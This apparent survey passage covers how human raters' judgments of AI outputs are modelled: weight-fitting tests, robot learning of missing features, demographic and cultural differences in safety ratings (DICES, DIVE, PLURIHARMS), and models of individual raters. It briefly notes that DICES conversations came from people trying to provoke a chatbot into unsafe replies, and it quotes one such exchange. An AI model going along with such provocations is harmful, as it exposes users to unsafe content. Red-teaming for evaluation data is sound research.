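This is weaker support for the additive model than it sounds, because the test was easy to pass. The 80 raters supplied only 180 comparisons, or just over two each. Any weights would have fitted the answers of 14 of the 78 raters who passed. A rater with a single comparison couldn't fail either. When Pan and colleagues raised the limit to eight comparisons per rater, the number of raters whom no weights fitted rose from two to four.

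A better test is whether the fitted weights predict the same raters' later judgments. With the four-comparison limit, the weights gave predictions for 110 later judgments that dominance could not decide. The rater had an overall preference in 106 of these, and the weights' predictions were wrong in 16 (15.1%). That is much better than guessing but much worse than the 0.7% error rate for dominance with the raters' own scores. A few early answers may not be enough to estimate the weights precisely. Raters may also change their weights with the question, for instance by caring more about harm when someone asks for medical advice. An unlisted good could also affect some of the later choices. Four comparisons per rater are too few to tell these explanations apart.

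The results for HUMAINE, a larger dataset, are similar. People compared two AI models on four criteria (task performance; communication style; interaction; and trust, ethics and safety) and named an overall winner. One model dominated in 78% of the 30,425 comparisons that Pan and colleagues tested, and in those comparisons, people who had an overall preference chose the other model only 0.9% of the time (196 of 22,437).

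They then limited each of the four weights to between 0.2 and 0.4. These limits also determine the predicted winner when three criteria favour one model and the fourth favours the other, since the three together weigh at least 0.6 and the fourth at most 0.4. This added 756 comparisons. People had an overall preference in 723 of them and went against the predicted winner in 28 (3.9%). A weight above 0.5 on the lone criterion would explain each of these 28 verdicts, so they don't point to an omission.

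In Pan and colleagues' figures, safety was the lone criterion in 225 cases and prevailed in 14 of them (6.2%), while the other three criteria prevailed in 14 of 498 (2.8%). Some people may give safety a very high weight or treat it as a veto, though the numbers are small. HUMAINE has no participant identifiers, so nobody can use it to check whether one set of weights fits all of a person's verdicts.

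### Detecting a missing feature in robot learning

The weights test gives a yes or a no, so a single slip can make a complete list of criteria look incomplete. Robotics researchers had already developed a graded alternative. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies people who push a robot arm to correct how it carries a cup. The robot plans its movements to minimise a cost, which is a weighted sum of *features* such as the cup's distance from the table. The features correspond to criteria in the weights test, and the pushes to verdicts. The robot's *hypothesis space* is all the cost functions it can form by changing the weights.

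Standard methods treat every push on the robot's arm as evidence about the weights. This goes wrong when the person cares about something that none of the features measure. Someone who pushes the arm away from their body may also lower the cup a little. If the robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people, it will start carrying the cup closer to the table. Raising the weight on kindness in case one would be the same mistake.

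Bobu and colleagues' solution is to estimate how well *any* cost function in the hypothesis space explains what the person did. The general version appears in Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, which extends the method to demonstrations, where a person guides the arm through the whole task. It assumes that the person chooses movement x with probability

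P(x | θ, β) = e^(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ e^(−β θ·Φ(x′))

Here Φ(x) contains the movement's total for each feature, θ contains the weights, and the sum runs over a sample of 1,500 possible movements. With only two movements to choose from, this is the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula with the gap between the scores multiplied by β. If β is 0, all movements are equally likely whatever the weights are. If β is very large, the person almost always picks the movement with the lowest cost.

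Many methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights θ, and call it the robot's *situational confidence*. They assign a probability to every combination of θ and β and update it with Bayes' rule after each demonstration. If some weights explain the demonstration well, the probability concentrates on those weights and a high β. If none do, it spreads over all the weights at low values of β. They also have to fix the overall size of θ, because doubling all the weights and halving β would give the same predictions.

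This calculation is too slow for a robot that must respond while someone is pushing it. For pushes, Bobu and colleagues use an approximation:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

In this formula, u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amounts, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ reflects how much people want to avoid effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push roughly straight down, so u is close to u* and β̂ is high. Someone who pushes mainly sideways, for a reason the features don't capture, lowers the cup only as a side effect. A much gentler push would have lowered it just as far, so β̂ is low. For instance, if k = 7, λ = 1 and ‖u*‖² = 4, a push with ‖u‖² = 4.5 gives a β̂ of 7, and a push with ‖u‖² = 14 gives 0.35.

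The robot then adjusts its weights:

new θ = old θ − α × p × (change in the features)

The step size is α, and p is the estimated probability that some cost function in the hypothesis space explains the push. The value of p depends on β̂ and on how well the change in the features fits the robot's weights. Bobu and colleagues calibrated this estimate on pushes from people they had told what to correct, so they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. Standard methods in effect always set p to 1. When p is near 0, the robot hardly learns from the push.

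### How well the robots detected missing features

In the demonstration study, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| Instruction to participants | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights |
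| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave high confidence in the wrong feature, distance from the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | One demonstration was often unclear, but all twelve together pointed to the right weights |

Under the first two instructions, the method worked as Bobu and colleagues had hoped. With the different starting position, some people who steered the cup away from their bodies also steered it away from the laptop, so a feature the robot already had could explain what they did. In case two of the loan example, kindness could stand in for privacy in the same way.

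The table task caused the opposite problem. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup at once and kept it low. Most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations appeared noisy under the method even though the robot had the right feature. Raters can cause a similar false alarm if they understand a criterion differently from the people who wrote it.

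Bobu and colleagues also tested the method on pushes from twelve further participants, and β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature people were trying to correct (p = 0.0017). In a user study, another twelve people corrected a robot that used either the new rule or the standard one. The robot's movements ended up significantly closer to the intended ones under the new rule when it lacked the relevant feature, and the two rules did about equally well when it had the feature.

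Participants reported that the new rule caused less unintended learning, but they didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because ignoring a push doesn't teach the robot what the push was for. In their earlier paper, Bobu and colleagues said that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature, but their method only detects that one is missing.

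### A flexible model or a wrong model of people

Bobu and colleagues describe two limits that also apply to tests on raters. They think the biggest problem is that a robot without the right feature may still explain a person's behaviour fairly well and attribute the rest to slight noise. This is more likely with a more flexible hypothesis space, because some cost function will fit almost any single demonstration. Only many varied demonstrations can reveal the missing feature, because no single cost function will explain them all. A rubric with fifty criteria has the same problem, since with so many weights to adjust, some set of weights will nearly always fit a few verdicts from one rater.

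The other limit is that low confidence may have nothing to do with the features. The formula assumes that people choose low-cost movements with a certain kind of randomness. If they choose in some other way, the robot's confidence will fall even when it has all the right features, and Bobu and colleagues' method can't be used to distinguish this from a missing feature. Similarly, either a veto or a missing criterion can leave a rater without any weights that fit.

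Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) show in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that a wrong model of people can also produce wrong conclusions about their values. In their example, a shopper buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In a simulation, a person who considered only routes that ended at a goal demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that they had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and it drew badly wrong conclusions about what they wanted. In the most extreme cases, such mistakes lead the robot to believe the opposite of what it should.

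Raters also overlook things. If a rater chooses reply A without noticing the brother's debts, an analyst who assumes the rater read everything will conclude that the rater cares little about privacy.

Low confidence can also come from a feature that exists but doesn't work properly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that trained with a vase standing on a laptop. If the laptop later moves without the vase, the robot's learned feature may stay with the wrong object. A robot that treats each such failure as a missing feature will keep adding new ones and may learn spurious patterns. Lourenço and colleagues propose using people's corrections near an object to work out whether an existing feature relates to it. If one does, the robot extends that feature's training data to cover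 the new position. Otherwise, it asks the person to teach it a new feature. The equivalent question for a rubric is whether it lacks a privacy criterion or has one that covers only the user's details and not the brother's.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot ask people what they meant. A person's demonstrations may pass a laptop at widely varying distances because the person doesn't care about the laptop, or because they care but were busy keeping the cup upright. The model multiplies each feature's weight, θᵢ, by the attention the person gives it, βᵢ. When βᵢ is close to zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't help. The robot therefore picks out the features that vary unusually widely, says it is uncertain how to handle them, and asks for new demonstrations with those features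 in mind. In a simulation and a user study, these questions recovered people's weights significantly better than random questions or passive data collection.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which movements people should compare. But both methods start from a list of candidate features, so the robot can ask about the laptop only if distance from the laptop is already on the list.

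## How safety ratings differ between demographic groups

Suppose the four raters who objected to the brother's debts in reply A were all women, while most of the six who accepted the reply were men. Ten raters are too few to show that women care more about privacy or that they are stricter raters in general, but several public datasets have far more raters and record each one's age, gender or ethnicity. Demographic groups differ on average in these datasets, though people within a group usually differ from one another much more. A gap between two groups can have several causes, and each needs a different fix.

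### The DICES dataset

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, published safety ratings of 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot. The people had instructions to provoke the chatbot into unsafe answers, and raters then judged its last reply. The dataset has two parts:

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the US and India | 123, all in the US |
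| Raters excluded for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 104 after exclusions |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

The questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of a policy on polarising topics and endorsements. Raters answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and can choose "other" for concerns not listed. Aroyo and colleagues then compute each rater's overall rating of a conversation, which is unsafe if any answer is "yes", and unsure if there is at least one "unsure" but no "yes". In DICES-350, just over 60% of the overall ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

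This rule gives every question the same power to decide the overall rating, so the rating does not reflect how raters weigh different harms. Two raters who give the same answers get the same rating, even if one cares only about bias and the other only about misinformation. The "other" option is a rare direct measure of omission, but it works only if raters think of the missing harm and report it.

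Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34%. They rated 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority rated them safe, and did the reverse for 4%. The experts may have recognised harms that other people missed, or they may simply have been stricter.

Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise caused by rater error, poor task design or low-quality items. They excluded raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. But each rater judged each DICES-350 conversation only once, so nobody can measure how often raters contradict themselves and use that to calculate how much of the disagreement between raters is persistent.

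### The "lynching tree" conversation

In one DICES-350 conversation, a person wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied "Great! I will be here when you return!" *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) uses this exchange to show how much a safety rating can depend on who gives it. Sixty-one raters called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, so a majority vote could go either way depending on the mix of raters.

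*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the paper, suggests that Black raters are more sensitive to lynching because of generations of racial violence against Black Americans. That is plausible, but the percentages come from only 16 Black and 9 White raters. By a simple test, a gap this large would occur by chance in roughly 2% to 4% of conversations even if the two groups had identical views. With 350 conversations to choose from, several such gaps could be accidental. Researchers would need to analyse many conversations together to find out whether the groups differ.

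### Modelling groups and individuals together

Homan and colleagues analysed 101,286 ratings by 252 people with *Bayesian multilevel models*. A simple average for each group can mislead, because a few very strict members can make a whole group look strict, and some groups may have rated worse conversations. The multilevel model estimates all these influences at once:

tendency to rate unsafe = α + αᵢ + γⱼ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

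Here α is a baseline, αᵢ is rater i's general strictness, and γⱼ is how unsafe raters generally find conversation j. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a certain demographic group and 0 otherwise, β is that group's effect, and ε is random variation. Two cutoffs divide the total into safe, unsure, and unsafe.

The model pools information across raters. It assumes that their strictness follows a bell curve and moves extreme estimates towards the average, especially for raters who gave few ratings. It treats conversations the same way. The Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

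An *intersectional effect* is the part of a group's tendency that adding up its separate characteristics doesn't explain. These are Homan and colleagues' estimates for three groups of women compared with White men, with age, education and the round of data collection held constant:

| Group | Effect of ethnicity | Effect of being a woman | Extra effect of the combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
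| White women | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| East Asian women | −0.01 | 0.20 | −0.78 | −0.59 |
| South Asian women | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

A positive number means more unsafe ratings. East Asian women are more lenient than White men, although the separate effects of gender and ethnicity would predict that they are slightly stricter. The 95% interval for their extra effect runs from −1.46 to −0.13, so the evidence for it is fairly good. The interval for South Asian women runs from −0.07 to 1.08 and just includes zero. Nearly all the South Asian raters lived in India, so their results may reflect country as much as ethnicity.

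Ethnicity and gender had no clear effect on their own for most groups, but age did: younger raters gave more "unsafe" ratings. The papers describe the direction of the age effect inconsistently, but the coefficients and plots both show this pattern. In the lynching conversation, however, older raters were more likely to choose "unsafe" (67% versus 55%), though a difference that size could easily be chance.

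Some of the most striking estimates are based on very few raters. Indigenous raters with a high school education or less were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71 and the study had only ten Indigenous raters. These ten also reacted more to severity than White raters did. Their estimated chance of giving an unsafe rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, a rise of 33 percentage points, compared with 11 for White raters.

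Even after the model accounts for demographics, individual raters' strictness has a standard deviation of about 0.8 on the scale in the table, so two people from the same group can easily differ by as much as the largest extra effect. Homan and colleagues also found that models with and without intersectional effects predicted about equally well.

### Which traits and which harms matter

Ratings depend on what people are judging as well as on who they are. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) compared the two influences using requests that a person might send to a chatbot, without replies. A language model wrote 62,612 requests at graded levels of harm, and an algorithm chose 150, most of them borderline. Each of 100 US raters scored all 150 from 0 to 100. The raters also reported their demographics and answered questionnaires about their values, moral views and empathy.

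| Predictors in the model | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the request, such as the kinds of harm involved | 27.3% |
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |

Raters gave higher harm ratings to requests involving child harm, self-harm or crime, and relatively low ones to requests involving psychological or social harm. Raters who had experience of toxic behaviour online or who often used social media tended to give higher ratings. Those who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict ratings on their own. Li and colleagues point out that rater traits could not have explained much of the variation, since most of it was between requests.

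Some harms also affected certain raters' scores more than others'. The effect of child harm varied with raters' race, sexual orientation and political affiliation, and sexual content had a larger effect on scores from raters who valued authority and power over universalism and benevolence. These differences were statistically significant but small, with coefficients of about 0.03.

This result looks like contested weighting, in which some raters give a listed harm more weight, but it could also come from raters seeing different amounts of child harm in the same request. The analysis can't separate the two because it used a language model's estimate of the child harm in each request for every rater. Pan and colleagues' work on MultiPref had a similar problem, since most apparent contradictions disappeared when they used each rater's own criterion scores.

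Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. Each person scored five chatbot replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies, with about three raters per reply.

Men rated replies as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives gave ratings about 27% higher than liberals, and Black participants gave ratings 44% higher than White participants. These percentages come from a regression on an ordered scale, so they probably refer to odds, not points. Black participants also gave higher ratings for sensitivity, but their ratings did not differ significantly on the other three criteria, which a general habit of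 giving high scores should also have affected.

Ali and colleagues analysed each criterion separately, and weights matter only when people combine criteria into an overall verdict, so none of these gaps is direct evidence of contested weighting. Men and women may have perceived different amounts of toxicity or had different standards for agreeing that a reply was toxic. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

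Differences in ratings between groups can carry over into the models trained on them. In a study by Ali and colleagues, models fine-tuned on liberals' ratings improved 5.0 percentage points more in emotional awareness than models fine-tuned on conservatives' ratings. On toxicity, models fine-tuned on women's ratings improved 3.4 points more than those fine-tuned on men's.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

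*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. The 637 raters came from 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age group and ethnicity, and people from at least 20 of these groups rated each image. They gave one score for how harmful they found the image and another for how harmful they thought others would find it.

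| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black rater gives a higher score than White rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Woman gives a higher score than man | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gen Z rater gives a higher score than Gen X rater | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The figures are probabilities, and 0.50 means no difference. All the differences were statistically significant, even the tiny ones between Gen Z and Gen X, so significance in a large dataset is a poor measure of how much a gap matters.

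The gaps between groups are narrower when raters judge harm to others. Many White raters who weren't bothered by an image may have understood that it would upset other people. If so, some of the gap in personal scores comes from differences in who feels hurt rather than in who notices the harm. But the question about harm to others asks raters to predict other people's reactions, and two groups can make the same prediction and both be wrong.

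Rastogi and colleagues also divided agreement within each group by that group's agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters, 1.30 for Black millennials and 1.39 for Black members of Gen Z, so Black raters agreed with one another more than with other people, especially within the two younger age groups. Agreement was still low. Mishra and colleagues, who reanalysed the DIVE data, report agreement of 0.257 among Black raters and 0.230 between Black raters and others, where 1 is perfect agreement.

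### Differences between cultures

Many datasets have raters from only one or two countries. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, screened 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that reported both raters' demographics and their country. They used the World Values Survey to group countries into cultural zones. The grouping places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

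Saakyan and colleagues fitted multilevel models similar to those of Homan and colleagues. Adding cultural zones to a model that already contained demographics improved its fit in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were DIVE and a dataset in which 97% of raters came from one zone. On average, cultural zones reduced the unexplained differences in strictness between raters by 4.6%.

They also looked for items that only one culture would consider unsafe. They divided the two scales into four quadrants and estimated the probability, H, that most people in each quadrant would call an item unsafe. For two quadrants, the probability that only the first would do so is

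S = H₁ × (1 − H₂)

An item is *culturally sensitive* if S is above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant. Roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets met this definition, including 130 of the 990 conversations in DICES-990. In another dataset, all five raters from one quadrant rated a post attacking the Roman Catholic Church as harmful, while none of the eight from another quadrant did.

The 10% figure is probably too high, because chance differences can satisfy the rule. A quadrant needs only three raters to count. If two of three raters call an item unsafe in one quadrant and none of three do in the other, S is 0.69 × 0.94 = 0.64, which is enough to qualify. If everyone had a 40% chance of calling an item unsafe, regardless of culture, about a fifth of items would still qualify with three raters in each of two quadrants. Most items in these datasets have more raters, which reduces this problem,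 but items that divide everyone evenly will often qualify regardless of the number of raters. Saakyan and colleagues found that the overall rate fell to about 3% with a stricter threshold of 0.7.

### How groups use a severity scale

Two groups may agree about which images are worse but use the numbers on a scale differently. Mishra and colleagues tested this with DIVE's five-point harm scale (0 to 4). They tried two references for which images were unsafe: the verdicts of raters trained to apply a safety policy, and the scores of all crowd raters outside the group under study.

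They measured two abilities. The first, *weighted recall area*, is the chance that a group gives a randomly chosen unsafe image a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The second, *monotonic precision area*, depends on

Precision(s) = the share of images with score s that the reference calls unsafe

A group does well on this measure if the share of unsafe images rises with each step up the scale. If images the group scored 3 are no more likely to be unsafe than those it scored 1, its higher scores don't indicate greater severity, at least by that reference.

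| Reference | Groups whose higher scores were least informative | Could they still tell unsafe images from safe ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters trained in the safety policy | Latinx and East Asian | About as well as other groups |
| The rest of the crowd | Black | Less well than other groups |

Black raters' scores were the same in both tests, so their low result in the second can't simply mean that they misused the scale. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgment may not capture severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it, while the policy may cover harms to those groups better. Developers who trained Black raters to match the crowd could lose evidence of harms that the crowd overlooks.

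Mishra and colleagues found similar differences in a dataset of 107,620 online comments that raters had scored for toxicity. Judged by the crowd's standard, higher toxicity scores were less informative when they came from groups for whom religion was important, and raters aged 18 to 24 did best overall. Mishra and colleagues say that such measures can't explain why groups differ, and they recommend doing qualitative research as well. They also warn against using the measures to exclude anyone.

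### From a gap to its cause

A gap between groups has at least four possible explanations, and different data would support each one:

| Possible cause | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| One group notices a harm that the objective doesn't list | Its members choose "other", or reject outputs that they score well on every listed criterion |
| One group gives a listed harm more weight | The groups give the same criterion scores but different overall verdicts, and only when criteria conflict |
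| One group knows context that the other lacks | The gap shrinks when a random half of the raters reads an explanation first |
| One group uses the scale differently | The gap is about the same on every item, including examples that both groups rank in the same order |

In the lynching conversation, a missing criterion is not the obvious explanation, because the objective already had questions about harmful content and unfair bias. Weights can't have affected how the answers were combined, because one "yes" was enough for an unsafe rating. The remaining explanations are that raters had different thresholds for saying "yes", or that they differed in what they knew or perceived about the words' implications. The suggestion that Black raters are more sensitive to lynching is compatible with either. Homan and colleagues modelled only the overall ratings, but DICES also contains the answers to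 each question. If White raters answered "unsure" about bias where Black raters answered "yes", for example, missing context would be more likely.

A group that gives more unsafe ratings than others may be better or worse informed. South Asian women gave more unsafe ratings than most raters, and Homan and colleagues report that the conversations on which these women disagreed most with other raters included some where they may have lacked cultural context. But coded racist language can look harmless to everyone except people with experience of it, and in that case the group that gives more unsafe ratings has the relevant knowledge.

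A difference in scale use should be fairly steady from one item to the next. Most of these models average group effects over all items, so a group that is slightly stricter about everything can have the same average as one that objects strongly to a few things. Homan and colleagues describe a term that would let the effect of race vary with the conversation. The models they report don't include it, though they do let the effect of race vary with the conversation's severity.

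Asking raters for their reasons is the most direct way to find an unlisted harm. DIVE includes 5,372 written comments, and *Just a strange pic* (2025) analysed comments on image safety to find considerations missing from the task's instructions and labels.

### How researchers chose the items

None of these studies selected items for their high scores on an objective. DICES consists of attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. Rastogi and colleagues prioritised images on which six earlier verdicts had split evenly, Li and colleagues favoured borderline requests, and Ali and colleagues used replies from a model without safety filtering. A good reward model would probably give many of these outputs low scores. Developers therefore can't use the 34% disagreement between experts and the crowd in DICES, or the 10% of items that are culturally sensitive, to estimate how often a high-scoring output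 will divide people.

The causes of disagreement may also differ. Training on an objective should remove many of the harms it lists, so groups would have fewer outputs to disagree about on those grounds. Unlisted harms would remain, and omissions might therefore account for a larger share of the disagreements. Developers could test this by having a panel as large and varied as the one in DICES rate their system's highest-scoring outputs.

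### Individuals or groups

Demographics only weakly predict how a particular person will rate something. In the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, age, gender and ethnicity together explained an average of about 5% of the differences in strictness between raters. They also cite earlier studies in which individual moral values or rating behaviour predicted safety labels better than demographics did.

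Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, found something similar when they correlated each DICES-350 rater's judgments with those of OpenAI's GPT-4. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107 across all raters and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups of the same race and gender, so knowing a rater's group often didn't narrow the spread at all.

Demographics also predict values poorly. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) surveyed annotators about their moral foundations, which are broad concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. It found no statistically significant relationship between annotators' demographic traits and their answers, and moral profiles varied widely within demographic groups.

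A person's own earlier ratings are more informative. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, predict individual people's scores for 50 requests, given scores for the other 100. Using the person's own scores, its predictions were off by an average of about 20 points out of 100. The average error was about 25 points when it was given the average scores of all raters instead, and 23 when it was given a written summary of the person's values.

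Saakyan and colleagues reply that collecting individual values or recruiting people by their rating habits is expensive and hard to scale, and that demographics are still a useful proxy. This is a good argument if the aim is to find missing criteria. The 5% figure covers only raters' general strictness, which can be almost identical in two groups that disagree sharply about a few items. To discover a harm, developers need at least one rater who recognises it, and recruiting people from many backgrounds makes finding one more likely. They can then ask that rater what was wrong, without assuming that everyone in the rater's group would agree.

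A small panel may miss differences between demographic groups. Movva and colleagues found that the average rating from three randomly chosen raters had a correlation of only 0.72 with the average of the full DICES-350 panel, while the averages of two random halves of the panel had a correlation of 0.95. Other datasets commonly use three raters, which is too few to represent even a handful of groups.

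Language models haven't been a good substitute for the missing raters. Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe, and its answers barely correlated with the real differences. Saakyan and colleagues tested newer and fine-tuned models on cultural quadrants and also found them unreliable. Fine-tuned models were somewhat better at identifying which items would divide cultures. The best reached 0.72 on a standard accuracy measure called F1, compared with about 0.67 for labelling every item as divisive. Developers could use such a model to decide which outputs to show to a more varied panel first.

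## Models that predict each rater's verdict

A person's earlier ratings predict their next one better than their demographic group does, so several research teams have built models of individual raters. In the loan example, a developer could use such a model to predict that a particular rater will reject reply A, which repeats private details about the brother's debts. The developer might also learn that the objective lacks a criterion for privacy, depending on how the model represents replies. Some models use named features, while others turn a reply into a long list of numbers that nobody can read.

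### Choosing whose verdicts count

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) modelled every annotator in a dataset so that developers could choose whose judgments an automatic moderator should imitate. They used the same 107,620 online comments as Mishra and colleagues. A total of 17,280 people had rated the comments for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five people rating each comment and most people rating only 20.

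The model works much like a film recommendation service. It predicts the score a rater would give to a comment that nobody has rated yet by combining numbers that represent the comment's text, the rater's groups, and the individual rater. The group numbers let the model use information from similar people, which helps because 20 ratings are so few. The individual numbers represent how that rater differs from the group.

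A developer then allocates the twelve seats of a jury, for example to six women and six men. The software randomly draws raters who fit the seats, predicts the score each would give the comment, and averages the twelve scores. It repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages, so a few odd juries hardly affect the result. The comment counts as toxic if the median is 1 or more.

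The software can also search for a *counterfactual jury*, the smallest change in seats that would reverse the verdict. If group k has pₖ seats now and pₖ* seats afterwards, it minimises

Σ (pₖ − pₖ*)²

while keeping twelve seats in total. Suppose one group would give a comment 0.8 on average and another would give it 1.5. With nine seats for the first group and three for the second, the average is 0.975 and the comment is not toxic. Moving a single seat raises the average to 1.03, which reverses the verdict.

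Gordon and colleagues tested how far the predictions were from individual raters' actual scores:

| Information given to the model | Average error on the 0–4 scale |
|---|---|
| The comment | 0.90 |
| The comment and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the rater's groups and the individual rater | 0.61 |

Much of the improvement may come from knowing how strict each rater is. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier finding that predictions become far more accurate after adding a fixed positive or negative amount for each rater. Two raters with the same criteria and weights can still differ in strictness, so good individual predictions alone are not evidence of an omission or of contested weights.

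They also asked 18 people who moderate communities on Discord, Reddit and similar platforms to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White raters and 31.5 times its share of non-binary raters. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose decisions were reversed and 37.2% of the time about the others. Some of the reversals may not be due to the choice of jurors, because the comparison also replaced the standard classifier with a more accurate model.

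In the loan example, a jury would reject reply A in case one if it had enough privacy-minded raters, and in case two if it had enough raters who highly value kindness. The counterfactual jury might need the same number of new jurors in both cases. A rater's numbers may well encode a concern for privacy, but a developer can't identify that concern by reading them. The developer learns whose verdicts decide the outcome and can then ask those people why.

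### Predicting how far raters will differ

Other models don't identify raters at all and predict only how divided they will be. Zhang and colleagues developed a reward model that gives each reply a mean score, μ, and a variance, σ². The gap between the scores of replies A and B then follows a bell curve with

mean = μ_A − μ_B and variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation, ρ, accounts for a rater's tendency to give similar scores to similar replies. During training, ρ is higher for pairs that more annotators called a tie. A score gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted share of each answer is close to the actual share.

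For instance, if A's mean is one point higher than B's and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, 84% of raters prefer A, 16% see a tie and almost nobody prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, 60% prefer A and 23% prefer B. A model with a single score for each reply would treat the two situations alike.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could identify the pairs on which annotators had strong and opposite preferences. Each figure below is the probability that a model ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing would give 0.5.

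| Type of reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.40–0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' training method | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' training method | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | not applicable | 0.65 |

For the single-score models, a small gap between two scores was treated as a sign of disagreement. These models did slightly worse than guessing because the gap was often larger on divided pairs. The new mean-and-variance model became able to detect disagreement without losing accuracy. It predicted annotators' choices on MultiPref 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the best single-score model. The other two models lost accuracy. On HelpSteer2, the best single-score model was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the model that predicts the probability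 of each score and 57.4% for the model trained with the older method. Even the top detection score, 0.65, is modest, because it means that about one comparison in three was in the wrong order.

These models are useful for choosing which outputs people should read. Zhang and colleagues ran the model in the last row on replies to prompts from WildBench, a benchmark on which a language model grades chatbots, and then read the 50 prompts with the most divisive replies. On 21 of them, some replies complied with the request and others refused, and eight prompts were unclear. The predicted spread helped them find the right prompts, but they found the causes by reading. Similarly, a wide spread for reply A would not show whether raters object to the disclosure or want more kindness.

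### Rules fitted to each rater

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes each rater by a short set of readable rules, called an *Annotator Policy Model*. The method starts with a fixed list of *concepts* that a text may contain. For DICES, the safety ratings of provoked chatbots, the list has 54 concepts, including "threats of violence", "disclosure of personal identifying information" and "model: changing the subject". A language model marks each concept as present or absent in each conversation.

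Two kinds of model predict a rater's verdicts. The first adds up a weight of zero or more for each concept present and predicts "unsafe" if the total is high enough. The second is a list of rules, each naming one or more concepts that must all be present, and it predicts "unsafe" if any rule applies. For example, one rule fitted to GPT-4o's labels requires both drug types and an exchange of goods or services.

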